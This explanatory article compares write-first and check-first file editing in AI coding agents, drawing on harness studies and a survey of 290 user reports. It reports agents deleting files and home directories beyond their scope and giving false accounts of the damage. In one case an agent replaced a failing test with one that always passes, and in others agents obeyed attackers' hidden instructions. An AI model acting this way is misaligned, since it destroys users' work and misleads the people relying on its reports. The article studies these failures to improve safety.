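# Writing before checking or checking before writing: how AI coding agents change files, and what each order means for filesystem safety

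## What is the difference between writing first and checking first?

An AI coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI, is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands to carry out a programming task. These agents commonly work on the user's own machine and files. Each change to a program involves writing the new text into the real file and checking whether it works, and an agent can do these in either order. If it writes first, the real file is exposed to its mistakes until it finds and repairs them. Checking first avoids this, but the agent then needs somewhere else to run the checks, which is awkward to provide for many of the checks programmers rely on.

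### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To read or change a file, it needs a harness, a program that carries out the model's requests and applies rules to them. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven harnesses, describes an agent as a model plus a harness.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command". For a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message. That message may be only a note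 that a file now exists. Bolin notes that the main output is often the code the agent has written or edited on the user's machine during the cycle.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) separates built-in tools, which read, write and search files through the harness's own code, from the shell tool, which runs any command the model gives it. With a built-in edit tool, the harness can inspect the new text after the model requests the edit and before the file changes. It can't do this when a shell command rewrites a file, because another program does the writing. At least one of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Mini-SWE-Agent, has no edit tool, so the model changes files with Unix text utilities.

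A built-in edit is the simpler way for an agent to change a file. The model specifies a file, a passage to replace and the replacement. The harness determines which file the path refers to and whether the agent may change it, then finds the passage and computes the full text that would result. That text is the candidate, a proposed version that has not yet been accepted, and the file it would be written to is the target file. Validation determines whether the candidate is accepted, and can be done by a parser, a type checker, a test suite or a person reading the change. The two orders differ in whether the candidate is written to the target file before or after validation.

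### Three orders

In the writing-first order, or write-before-validate, the harness writes the candidate to the target file and the checks run there. Most people will have seen agents work this way. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical response to the request "fix the failing tests", in which the model runs the tests, reads the code, edits the files and runs the tests again. Aider, an open-source agent, builds the same sequence into its harness. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), a source-code comparison of thirteen agents, describes how Aider applies an edit, runs a linter (a program that looks for likely errors in source code) and the tests, and sends any error output back to the model for another try, up to a fixed number of rounds.

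In the checking-first order, or validate-before-write, the tool holds a candidate change outside the target file until the change passes its check. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) describes an edit tool that parses the modified file into a syntax tree, a structured form of the source text, and commits the change only if the tree is valid. Moatless Tools, one of the agents in Rombaut's sample, has a mode that keeps all modified files in memory without writing them to disk, mainly so that it can explore several solutions side by side.

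A third order, between these two, is to write, check, and undo the write if the check fails. The early research agent in *SWE-agent* (2024) does this. Its edit command changes the file, runs the linter flake8 on it and restores the old text if the linter finds one of a short list of errors. The model reads in the command's description that in case of an error "the edit will not be executed". This simplification is harmless to the model, which next receives an error message, a view of the rejected version and the original code. But another program that read the file during the check would get the rejected version.

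### A broken settings file

Suppose a web project keeps settings such as its port number and database address in `settings.json`. A development server is running the unfinished site on the programmer's machine, and it reloads the file on every change. The user asks the agent to add a request timeout. The agent's first candidate is missing a comma, so it isn't valid JSON. Suppose also that a parser takes one second to check a candidate and the model takes ten seconds to produce a second, correct one.

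| Time | Writing first | Write, check, undo | Checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s: first candidate ready | Harness writes it. Server reloads, fails on the missing comma and stops answering. | Harness writes it. Server reloads, fails and stops answering. | Harness holds it in memory. Server runs on the old settings. |
| 1 s: parser reports the error | Broken text stays in the file. Server stays down. | Harness restores the old text. Server reloads and recovers. | Harness discards the candidate. Server runs on the old settings. |
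| 11 s: second candidate ready | Harness writes it. Server reloads and comes back with the timeout. | Harness writes it. Server reloads with the timeout. | Harness holds it in memory. Server runs on the old settings. |
| 12 s: parser finds no error | Harness accepts it. File does not change. | Harness accepts it. File does not change. | Harness writes it. Server reloads with the timeout. |

Writing first takes the server down for eleven seconds. Undoing the write cuts this to one second but requires an extra reload. Checking first keeps the server up throughout, with one reload. All three runs end with the same file and the same report of success, so an evaluation of the finished result alone could not distinguish them.

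Losing a development server for eleven seconds does little harm, and a lone programmer watching the screen may not need a safeguard against it. The harm would be greater if the faulty candidate parsed as JSON but replaced the test database's address with the live one's, and the server updated the database's tables whenever it started. Restoring the settings file would not undo the changes to the live tables. Checking first would help here only if one of the checks caught the wrong address, which a JSON parser cannot do.

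### Acceptance safety and write-time safety

The example mixes two properties that are easy to confuse. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (Iscan, 2026) describes a research agent that writes each candidate into the target file before validating it. The paper states that "acceptance safety and write-time safety are different claims." It claims acceptance safety for its system and disclaims write-time safety.

Writing first and checking first can each be stated as an invariant, a condition that must hold at every moment of a run. Let *f(t)* be the content of the target file at time *t*, let *x₀* be its content before the agent started, and let *P(t)* be the set of candidates that have passed validation by time *t*. We assume that only the agent changes the file.

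*Acceptance safety*: whenever the harness reports a candidate *c* as successful at time *t*, *c* is in *P(t)*.

*Write-time safety*: at every time *t*, *f(t)* is either *x₀* or a member of *P(t)*.

Writing first can satisfy acceptance safety but not write-time safety. In the settings example, it violates write-time safety from the start until the twelfth second. This includes the last second, when the text in the file was already correct, because no check had yet passed it. Undoing a bad write shortens the violation but doesn't remove it. Checking first can satisfy both invariants, provided that the harness writes exactly the text it checked. However, write-time safety doesn't guarantee acceptance safety. A harness could keep every bad candidate out of the file and still falsely report that the job was done.

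Both invariants depend on which checks count as validation, and a harness can write before one check and after another. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before each file edit, and the tests run afterwards. This is checking first if validation means the user's approval, but writing first if it means the tests.

Many agents do not strictly guarantee even acceptance safety. Of the thirteen agents in Rombaut's study, only Moatless Tools gives the model a dedicated validation tool. In most of the others, the model can run the tests as an ordinary command but doesn't have to. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes an ordinary loop that stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more context, and hands back "something it believes works". The experimental harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automatically checks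 a Python file after every edit, but only appends the findings to the tool's output. The edit stays and the model can carry on regardless, so the check is advisory and hardly counts as validation.

### Static and dynamic checks

Even if checking first satisfies both invariants, some agents write first, largely because of the checks involved. These checks fall into two types.

Static checks examine a program's text without running it. The simplest is parsing, and others look for undefined names, duplicate arguments in a function definition, or values of the wrong type. Many need only the text, which can stay in memory while they run. SWE-agent's linting step looked for bad indentation, syntax errors, undefined names and duplicate arguments, all within one file. Since flake8 can read source text from standard input as well as from a file, writing the file first was convenient but not necessary.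 Type checks are somewhat harder to run before writing, because a value's type often depends on definitions in other files, and the checker then needs a consistent view of the whole project with the proposed change included. Static checks also require the right tools to be available. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses a language server, a background program that analyses code for editors, for one of its checks, and silently skips that check if no server is running for that file type.

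Dynamic checks run the program or part of it, for example by importing a module, executing a test suite or building a project. They usually need files on disk, because a test runner searches directories for tests and a compiler follows references from file to file. They also catch errors that static checks miss, such as a function that parses correctly but returns the wrong number.

Iscan's pipeline combines the two families. It checks syntax, undefined names, interface contract, import, runtime and behaviour, in that order, and stops at the first failure. The first three stages examine the text and take little compute, and the last three execute the candidate. A harness could easily run the first three on text in memory. For the last three, it has to put the candidate on disk, either in the real project or in a copy. A faithful copy also needs the installed dependencies, the test data and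 perhaps a database and a free network port.

Running a dynamic check in a copy of the project is not enough to make it safe, because the check is itself a program that can affect files outside the copy. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs an ordinary build command on a project with a malicious dependency. The dependency's build script reads the user's private SSH key, which gives access to remote machines, and alters the user's shell configuration. Both files are outside the project, so building in a separate directory would not have protected them. Checking first keeps an unproven candidate out of the target file, but keeping it away from everything else while it runs requires a sandbox, an operating-system boundary on what a program can reach.

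Checking every edit before writing it can also block steps of a sound change, because such changes often pass through unsound intermediate states. The SWE-agent paper describes an agent trying to remove an argument from a Python function whose body still used it. Removing the argument from the header left the name in the body undefined, so the linter rejected the edit. The agent had to either delete the uses first or do everything in one edit, which it couldn't do because its file-viewing window was too small to show the whole function. A harness that checks every edit therefore restricts the order in which the model can work. Checking only when the whole change is complete avoids this, but the harness must then hold a growing set of modified files somewhere (this is called staging) while letting the agent read and test them as though they were already in place. Writing first lets the agent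 read and test the files in place without staging, which probably explains more of its popularity than any considered view about safety.

### Three questions about one write

A write can also go wrong when its content is correct. In the settings example, the agent could have written its corrected JSON to a settings file in the user's home directory. The JSON would have parsed, but the user never allowed a write there. The harness could also crash while saving the corrected version and leave a truncated file. This would break write-time safety just as a missing comma does, because no check passed the truncated text.

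A safe write therefore has to meet three separate conditions: the content is good, the user permits this write in this place, and the write completes as intended without losing anyone else's work. Fan and colleagues' harness checks the first two separately. Before an edit, one gate rejects any path that leads outside the project, and another classifies the action as allowed, forbidden or in need of the user's consent. The harness checks the content only after the write. A further gate helps meet the third condition by refusing to overwrite a file that the agent has not read in the current session and by comparing a hash, a short fingerprint of the content, to detect outside changes.

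One path can cover all three. *Cassette-Editor* (2026) describes a video editor in which a person and an AI agent work on the same timeline. To make a change, the editor checks the document's version, applies the change to a copy and checks the copy against 110 rules. Some rules concern content, such as one transition per cut, and others concern authority, so a user can protect a shot from the agent. If no blocking violation remains, the editor applies the whole change to the project atomically (all at once or not at all). Otherwise, the project stays as it was.

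The video editor has an easier job than a coding agent because it controls its own document and its rules can inspect the proposed timeline directly. No single program controls a project directory. The server, the compiler and the user's text editor can read it at any time, any shell command can write to it, and the most informative checks have to run the candidate.

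## How do coding agents damage files in practice?

Most of the public evidence on how coding agents damage files comes from users' complaints. Zhong and colleagues were the first to study these complaints systematically, using 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Most of the harm was overwritten or deleted files. Checking proposed code could have prevented some of the overwriting, but many of the deletions came from shell commands, where there was no proposed code to check.

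### Where the reports come from

Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, the public pages where users report problems to a program's developers. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32, Copilot for 28 and the other eight harnesses for 35. The researchers excluded repeat reports of the same event and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

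Of the 290 reports, 158 were classed as incidents, with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack the agent, and 83 as weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated impact. The total is not a count of damaged projects, because it includes reports such as a request for warning labels on destructive commands and several complaints that Codex kept asking for approvals the user had already given.

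The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, including those 100, so its labels could be compared with theirs. The researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The paper doesn't state how often the agent's labels differed from theirs, so small differences between categories shouldn't carry much weight.

### What the agents did

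The study measures impact only for the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row below leaves out reports that did not contain the answer, and some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Question | Share of reports with a known answer |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote over files or corrupted them 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Did the harm reach beyond the project? | Yes in 42%: system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13% |
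| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

Coding agents have replaced source code with placeholder stubs, cut files to zero bytes and replaced real data with generated data. Cline, an open-source agent, overwrote a whole file of credentials with a single variable. A Claude Code subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) filled a user's disk with an 851 GB output file.

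Deletions ranged from single files to whole drives. In many of the cases where agents damaged files outside the project, they had a legitimate reason to work there, since programs read the user's configuration files and package managers install into shared directories. One agent removed the entire compiler toolchain while trying to fix a missing header file.

An agent that writes first has to notice a bad write before it can repair it. In 68% of the reports where the agent's reaction is known, it didn't notice. A Copilot user described an agent that erased a file's contents, said that no problems had occurred and told the user to fix the file. But the 68% isn't a failure rate for writing first, because the user has nothing to report when an agent breaks a file, sees the error and repairs it a minute later.

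Users could not fully reverse 40% of the harms, which were often losses of work that existed in only one place. Git can restore any version the user has committed, but not edits made since the last commit. In one report, Claude Code destroyed two days of uncommitted work by resetting a repository while several instances of the agent were working on the project.

### Why the safeguards did not stop it

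Zhong and colleagues assigned causes to all 290 reports, including the weaknesses. A report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

| Role | Main causes | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Model: 168 reports | Wrong action: 130 | Wrong goal 76, wrong scope 50, incorrect use of a tool 27 |
| | Instructions not followed: 56 | Ignored 38, lost from the model's context 28 |
| | Obeyed an attacker's hidden instructions: 21 | |
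| Harness: 218 reports | Guardrail failure: 147 | Rules that do not cover the shell 77, filters that misjudge a command's effect 52, sandboxes that fit the work badly 41 |
| | Rigid policy: 130 | |
| User: 105 reports | Approved everything automatically: 80 | |
| | Approved without useful information: 31 | |

A model with the wrong goal does something other than what the user asked. For example, Copilot deleted a directory that a user had asked it to rename, destroying a full day's work. A model with the wrong scope does the right kind of thing to too many files. Another Copilot user asked the agent to delete the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. An agent can also use a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", but the shell reads an unquoted tilde as the user's home directory, so the command deleted the home directory instead.

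Users often write standing rules to prevent such mistakes, but a model can ignore or lose them. A model can only take in a limited amount of text, so the harness shortens the record of a long session to make room. The study counts 28 reports in which this removed the user's instructions. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone would not solve this, because it would no longer have the instructions.

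The harness failures occur because the safeguards check a command's text, which doesn't reliably show what the command will do. A harness's rules for its own edit tool do not cover shell commands, so harnesses filter those by their text. But different commands can do the same thing, and a command's effect can vary with the 환경 in which it runs. Sandboxes limit the effects directly, but they often block ordinary builds and tests, which leads users to turn them off. They also don't protect the files inside their boundary.

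The count for rigid policies includes rules that were too loose and rules that were too strict. One Cursor user switched off delete protection to let the agent clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Some users also approve everything in advance, because a long session can produce hundreds of approval prompts. Others read the prompts but see only a command, which may not show which files it will change.

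The harness is a cause in more reports than the model is, but that doesn't mean it is more dangerous. In many cases the model made the mistake and the harness failed to stop it, so both count as causes. The 83 weaknesses probably also raise the harness figure, because many describe a faulty safeguard that no model had yet bypassed.

### Two deletions in 2026

The study's reports end in March 2026. In September, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on Windows in 103 seconds. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a copy of the project used for testing. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new script to delete the old copy first.

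The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. These led to the live project. A safe cleanup script would have removed the links without touching the folders they led to, but the agent's script followed the links and deleted what it found. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted items, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror.

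The developer had asked for a form of checking first. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a summary of TechRadar's reporting, the developer told the agent to copy the necessary files, correct and test the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. Ten of eleven repair tasks went well, and the eleventh was to rebuild the mirror. The copy contained links to the originals, so the two were not really separate.

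The script also deleted files in the project's `.git` folder, where git keeps its history. Git's index survived, so git could still list thousands of file names, but their stored contents were gone. The developer had no current copy in a remote repository. The agent recognised the harm and told the developer to stop and read its message, but the script had already finished.

All of these details, including the file counts, come from the developer's own account. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* attributes them to a Reddit post that has since disappeared, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* presents the deletion as established fact, but its source is TechRadar. The mechanism is plausible, because the 290 reports include an earlier one in which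 Claude Code followed junctions while removing worktrees (extra working copies of a git repository) and deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.

In the other case, an agent deleted a home directory while testing a safeguard against deletion. The developer, Guillemot, describes in *Bad news* (2026) how he asked Claude Fable to stop other agents from filling the disk with temporary files. Each agent was to get its own part of `/tmp`, the system's directory for such files, and a script would clear that part afterwards. Guillemot complained that the script was too complicated, and Fable began an unrequested critical review of its design. The review twice triggered an automatic safety filter, which switched the work to an older model, Opus 5, and then to Opus 4.8.

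Opus 4.8 correctly identified that a link inside `/tmp` could cause a cleanup script to delete data elsewhere, nearly the same danger as in the September case. It wrote a deletion script that was supposed to block any deletion outside `/tmp`, then ran it on Guillemot's home directory to prove that the safeguard worked. The safeguard failed. By Guillemot's account, all that remained was `/tmp`, including the junk he had wanted to remove, and the agents' session logs.

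Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a loss of 700 GB and a week's work. But according to Guillemot's thread, many of the files were on GitHub, and Codex pieced others together from fragments left on the disk. The sequence of events again comes from the user. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to an older model may have contributed, but nobody ran the same test with Fable.

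OpenAI has confirmed a related fault in its own product. Willison (2026) quotes a statement by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI about "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access with neither a sandbox nor automatic review. The model tried to change the variable that holds the home directory's location to point to a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This evidence is stronger than a user's post because the agent's developer investigated and described the cause. In all three cases, the agent was managing a temporary or disposable area when it destroyed permanent files.

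### What the reports cannot show

None of this shows how risky it is to use a coding agent. The expected number of incidents in the study is *n* × *p* × *r*, where *n* is the number of sessions users ran, *p* is the fraction that caused harm, and *r* is the fraction of harmful sessions that ended up in the study. The study found 158 incidents, but nobody outside the companies knows *n*, and nobody knows *r*. If there were 100 million sessions and one harmful session in a hundred reached the study, 158 incidents would be consistent with a harm rate of about 1 in 6,000. If only one in ten thousand did, the rate would be about 1 in 60. Jucan (2026), in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor*, reports that OpenAI called the deletions rare, but "a handful of reports" is also a count without a number of sessions to divide it by.

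The mix of harms is uncertain too, because people are more likely to post about a lost home directory than about a truncated file they quickly restored. Suppose that agents truncate nine files for every home directory they delete, and that users report 1% of truncations and 20% of deletions. Deletions would then make up 10% of the harms but 69% of the reports. The same bias probably inflates the share of harms that users could not fully reverse (40%) and the share they noticed at once (83%). Users can't report harms they never notice, and the study's cases of unaware users come from security researchers.

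Report counts are also unreliable for comparing harnesses. Claude Code has more than three times as many reports as Copilot, but this could reflect more users, heavier use or a busier issue page. A single fault can also produce many reports. Five of the Copilot reports about erased code have GitHub issue numbers between 14016 and 14021, which suggests that one bad release caused several of them. The study removed repeat reports of the same event, but reports from different users who hit the same fault count as separate events.

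These limits weaken the reports as evidence of how often agents damage files. The reports are much better evidence of how the damage happens, because one well-documented case is enough to show that files can be damaged in that way.

### Would checking the code first have helped?

The table roughly sorts examples of damage by whether running a parser, type checker or test suite on the new text before it reached the target file would have prevented the harm. The study does not sort its reports this way, so the sorting relies on its descriptions. All the examples except the two 2026 deletions come from the list in Zhong and colleagues.

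| Kind of harm | Example | Would a content check have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| An edit breaks a source file | Copilot removed parts of existing code and left syntax errors | Usually. A parser rejects the candidate. |
| An edit removes valid content | Cline overwrote a credentials file with one variable | Rarely. The shorter file is still valid. |
| An edit weakens the tests | Cursor replaced a failing test with one that always passes | No, if the agent can edit the tests that judge its work. |
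| A shell command deletes files or discards work | Claude Code reset a repository and lost two days' work | No. There is no candidate. |
| An agent's own script deletes files | The two 2026 deletions | Only if a test covers the dangerous case and runs on disposable files. |
| A file lands in the wrong place | Copilot created project files in the wrong Windows directory | No. The content is correct. |
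| The agent leaks a secret | Claude Code displayed passwords and access tokens in the conversation | No. Nothing is written. |
| The harness itself destroys a file | Cursor deleted source files when the user rejected a change | No. The user's check had worked. |

Checking first clearly succeeds only with the first kind, and even there much depends on the check. An empty Python file parses without error, so a parser would accept a candidate that had lost all its code. A test suite would probably catch the loss if some test used the missing code. Documents and logs usually have neither a parser nor tests. When Gemini CLI overwrote hundreds of lines of one project's log, only a comparison with the old version could have caught it.

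Writes made up 44% of the harmful operations in the study, so a content check could have prevented at most about that share, plus any deletions made by an edit that emptied a file. It could not have prevented the leaks or most of the deletions. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of one such deletion, in which Claude Code ran a command to remove three project folders and the user's home directory. The command added no new text to check, so even a perfect test suite would not have prevented the deletion.

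The two 2026 deletions are harder to classify because both began with code the agent had written. Both scripts would have passed a syntax check. Testing the September script on a small dummy mirror would have revealed the fault only if the mirror contained a junction. In Guillemot's case, the agent thought of the right test but ran it against the real home directory, so the test itself caused the deletion.

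Checking first could still have helped in these cases if the check had covered the effect of the deletion. In a dry run, a script lists the files it would delete without deleting them. A dry run of the September script that followed the same links would have listed 55,550 files, far more than the 7,332 in the old mirror. In another of the study's cases, an agent copied 110 legal documents out of Apple's iCloud storage and then deleted the originals. The copies were zero-byte placeholders because the documents' contents had never been downloaded to the machine. Comparing the sizes of the copies and originals before the deletion would have saved the documents.

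## What happens when candidates go straight into the target file?

When an agent writes first, each rejected candidate stays in the real file until the next one replaces it. If the agent runs out of attempts, the last one may stay for good. This usually does less harm than the deletions in the previous section, but it depends directly on whether the agent writes or checks first. PYTHALAB-MERA, the research agent for which Iscan disclaims write-time safety, is a useful example because the paper prints its whole loop and reports how many attempts it took. Agents in everyday use mostly make smaller edits and get faster feedback, but they also leave faulty text in the file until the model repairs it.

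### The PYTHALAB-MERA loop

PYTHALAB-MERA is a controller around a small language model whose weights never change. The controller chooses what the model reads before each attempt, such as records of earlier failures or functions from programs that passed. Each task calls for a single Python file, `algorithm.py`, and the model gets three attempts to produce it. One attempt runs as follows:

1. The controller builds a prompt from the request, the current text of `algorithm.py`, the last validation report and any records it has retrieved.
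2. The model returns a complete source file inside a marked code block, and the controller extracts it. If there is no code to extract, the controller records a failed attempt and leaves the file alone.
3. The controller overwrites `algorithm.py` with the candidate.
4. The controller runs the six checks listed earlier, from syntax to behaviour, and stops at the first failure.
5. If the candidate passes, the run ends. Otherwise the controller adds the validation report to the history and starts the next attempt.

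The acceptance rule is *A* = *V* × *J*. *V* is 1 if the candidate passed or skipped every check, and 0 otherwise. *J* is 0 only if an optional judge, which runs after the checks, rejects the candidate with high confidence. The judge can therefore reject a candidate that passed the checks but can't accept one that failed. Because a skipped check counts as a pass, acceptance means less when a task has no behavioural tests, since the file ran but its results weren't tested.

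The candidate has already replaced the old file by the time the controller computes *A*. Iscan writes that "validation determined acceptance rather than write authorization". The notes that accompany the software describe a staged design, but Iscan explains that the notes are background and that the measured runs did not use that design. Someone who read only the notes could easily think, wrongly, that staging protected the files in those runs.

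Overwriting the file also affects the next attempt. The prompt includes the current text of `algorithm.py`, so the model's second attempt starts from its rejected first one. This lets the model repair a nearly correct program instead of starting again, but the target file also serves as the agent's working draft.

The controller limits which commands it starts, how long they run and how much output it keeps. The last three checks all execute the candidate, and these limits do not control what the candidate does while it runs. Iscan lists untrusted generated code as a remaining risk and does not claim formal safety.

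### How many rejected candidates reached the file?

Iscan's main experiment used three programming tasks from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. The tasks were the standard algorithms Q-learning, SARSA and value iteration. The model was qwen3:4b, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Iscan ran each task three times under three conditions: PYTHALAB-MERA, a baseline in which the model refined its own answers, and GRACE, which extends PYTHALAB-MERA with extra repair hints.

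PYTHALAB-MERA passed in 8 of 9 runs, and the other two conditions passed in none. This comparison tests memory and retrieval, not the order of writing, because all three conditions wrote to the file before checking and used the same model, checks and limit on attempts. The evidence about memory is also limited, because on a broader set of 11 tasks, with one run each, PYTHALAB-MERA passed all 11 and the other two passed 10 each.

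The paper doesn't report how many rejected candidates were written to `algorithm.py`, but its averages give an upper limit. PYTHALAB-MERA averaged 1.556 attempts per run over nine runs, or 14 in total. Eight were accepted, so at most six rejected candidates reached the file. The number could be lower because an attempt with no extractable code writes nothing. The table applies the same calculation to the other conditions.

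| Condition | Runs passed | Attempts | Rejected candidates written, at most | Runs that may have ended with one in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PYTHALAB-MERA | 8 of 9 | 14 | 6 | 1 |
| Self-refinement baseline | 0 of 9 | 27 | 27 | 9 |
| GRACE | 0 of 9 | 25 | 25 | 9 |

The last column is an inference from the printed algorithm, which has no step that restores the original file. After a third rejection, the controller returns a failed result and the final validation report, so the last candidate appears to stay in the target file. The controller's record of each attempt includes the candidate but has no field for the original file. The software may do something the printed algorithm omits.

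The averages for each task also show where the six rejections occurred. The three Q-learning runs took five attempts in total. The run that failed should have used all three of its attempts, which leaves one for each of the two that passed. Three rejections therefore came from the failed run, and the last rejected candidate probably stayed in the file. The other three came from the SARSA runs, where an accepted candidate eventually replaced the rejected ones. Value iteration passed on the first attempt in every run.

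A rejected candidate could also stay in the file for minutes. The baseline's runs averaged 700 seconds. If the three attempts took equal time and each produced code, the first candidate reached the file within 233 seconds, and the file held rejected or untested text for at least the last 467 seconds. A program that opened the file at a random moment during the run would have had at least a two-in-three chance of reading such text. This probably did no harm in the experiment, since `algorithm.py` existed only for the task.

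Parsing these candidates first would not have kept most of them out of the target file. Iscan reports that the baseline's runs ended mainly in crashes and wrong results. Under the fail-fast order, a candidate must parse and import before it reaches the checks that find those faults. The controller would have had to run such a candidate somewhere else to reject it before writing it to the target file.

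A better model would reduce both temporary and lasting exposure to rejected candidates, but lasting exposure would fall proportionally faster. Suppose the agent has up to three attempts, each of which passes independently with probability *q*. The chance that it writes at least one rejected candidate is 1 − *q*, and the chance that it leaves one in the file is (1 − *q*)³. At *q* = 0.9, the agent would write a rejected candidate to the file in one run in ten, but leave one there in only one in a thousand. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, so rejected candidates would remain in the file more often than this estimate suggests.

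### Post-edit diagnostics

Many coding agents use a milder form of writing first, with advisory checks like those in Fan and colleagues' harness. The harness usually changes a passage rather than the whole file, then runs a linter or type checker and passes the findings to the model. These checks are meant to help the model fix its mistakes quickly, for example by correcting an undefined name before it uses a turn to run the tests.

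According to Aider's *Linting code for LLMs with tree-sitter* (2024), Aider has linted after every model edit since May 2024 and shows the model each error with the relevant surrounding code. Aider's *Linting and testing* describes linting as the default and running the test suite after each edit as an option the user has to turn on.

Claude Code checks less by default. Before an edit, it checks that the text to be replaced appears in the file exactly as the model gave it, and only once unless the model asked to replace every occurrence. This prevents an edit in the wrong place but doesn't test the new code. Anthropic's tool reference describes a language-server tool that reports type errors and warnings after each edit, but the tool is inactive until the user installs a plugin for the programming language, and it doesn't run in cloud sessions.

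Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, combines a fast check with a slower one. According to the company's *Language Server Protocol (LSP)*, the harness writes the file, parses it within microseconds and, if the syntax is valid, sends the text to a language server. The harness then reports only errors that did not exist before the edit. A server that is already running usually replies in 10 to 90 milliseconds, but the harness holds up the edit for only about 80 milliseconds in total. If the result arrives later, the harness adds it to the output of the model's next tool call. If the model tries to finish while a check is still running, the harness waits up to five seconds for it.

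If the language server crashes or is missing, Hermes silently falls back to the syntax check and the write goes ahead. This makes sense for a tool that gives advice, because a broken language server would otherwise stop all work. But the model can't treat the absence of reported type errors as evidence that the types are right.

OpenCode, an open-source agent, has moved away from automatic diagnostics. A third-party reading of its source code, *LSP / 诊断 / 上下文增强*, describes OpenCode changing the file, notifying the language server and adding any errors to the tool's output. But OpenCode's *LSP Servers* describes the feature as off by default, because language servers can fall out of step with the files, use a lot of memory and slow the agent down. The version 2 documentation describes file tools that return no language-server diagnostics, and recommends having the agent run the project's own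 lint, type-check and test commands.

Automatic diagnostics also tend to miss changes made through the shell. In Fan and colleagues' harness, the built-in file tools trigger the diagnostics, so a model with only a shell gets none. Models with strong shell skills still performed well in that condition, which suggests they can manage without automatic diagnostics. But the condition also removed several other tools and checks, so it doesn't isolate the value of diagnostics.

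In Claude Code, users can build stronger checks with hooks, commands that the harness runs at set points in a session. A hook that runs before an edit can block it. One that runs afterward can report a problem but "can't undo actions since the tool has already executed", according to Anthropic's hooks guide. Another type runs when the model is about to finish and can make it continue if the tests fail.

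That last type comes close to acceptance safety, but it has two exceptions. If the hook blocks the model eight times in a row with no tool call in between, Claude Code overrides it. Claude Code also doesn't run the hook when the user interrupts the session, so if a user presses Escape after a faulty edit and before the tests, the edit stays in the file.

### The case for writing first

Writing first guarantees that the agent tests the same files it delivers. A copy of a project can pass its tests when the original would fail, or the reverse, because the copy lacks an untracked settings file or a script refers to the original by its full path. Writing first also saves the time and disk space needed to make a copy, which may be considerable for a project with a large database.

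An agent that writes straight into the target file can also check its change with programs that are already running. A development server that reloads on every change, for example, shows whether the whole application starts. Claude Code can run such servers in the background and watch their logs for errors. In the earlier example of the missing comma, the server's failure was the damage, but the agent would also have learned from it within moments that the settings file was broken. For a programmer working alone on a disposable test setup, such fast feedback may be worth the damage.

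The strongest practical argument for writing before checking is that some changes take several steps and cause temporary errors along the way. Suppose an agent has to rename a function that four other files use. If it changes the definition first, all four files refer to a name that no longer exists. If it changes one of those files first, that file refers to a name that does not exist yet. A harness that rejected every edit that caused a new error anywhere in the project would block the agent either way.

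The agent can get round this by adding the new name beside the old one, switching the four files to the new name and then deleting the old one. But this takes more edits and doesn't work for every change. The early *SWE-agent* avoided much of the problem by checking only one file at a time. Hermes avoids it by not blocking at all. If a second edit to the same file arrives before the first check has finished, the harness reports the first edit's errors only if the second has not fixed them.

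Frequent checks can also distract the model. A developer on Hacker News (2025) advised against running the tests after every file change, because they will fail until the change is complete and the failures will fill the model's context. The developer recommended running them when the model is about to finish.

This is a good argument for checking a whole change rather than each edit, but it doesn't require the unfinished change to be in the target files. The agent needs files that its tools can read and that it may leave broken for a while, and these can be in a separate working copy. Only writing to the target avoids the work of creating a copy and keeping it faithful, and lets the user's own editor and servers react at once.

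### Who else uses the rejected version?

Those immediate reactions are also the main danger, because other programs cannot distinguish a rejected candidate from an accepted one. Neither Iscan nor the makers of these agents report how often another program has acted on a rejected candidate, so the size of the risk is unknown. But the way common tools work makes it clear enough how this can happen.

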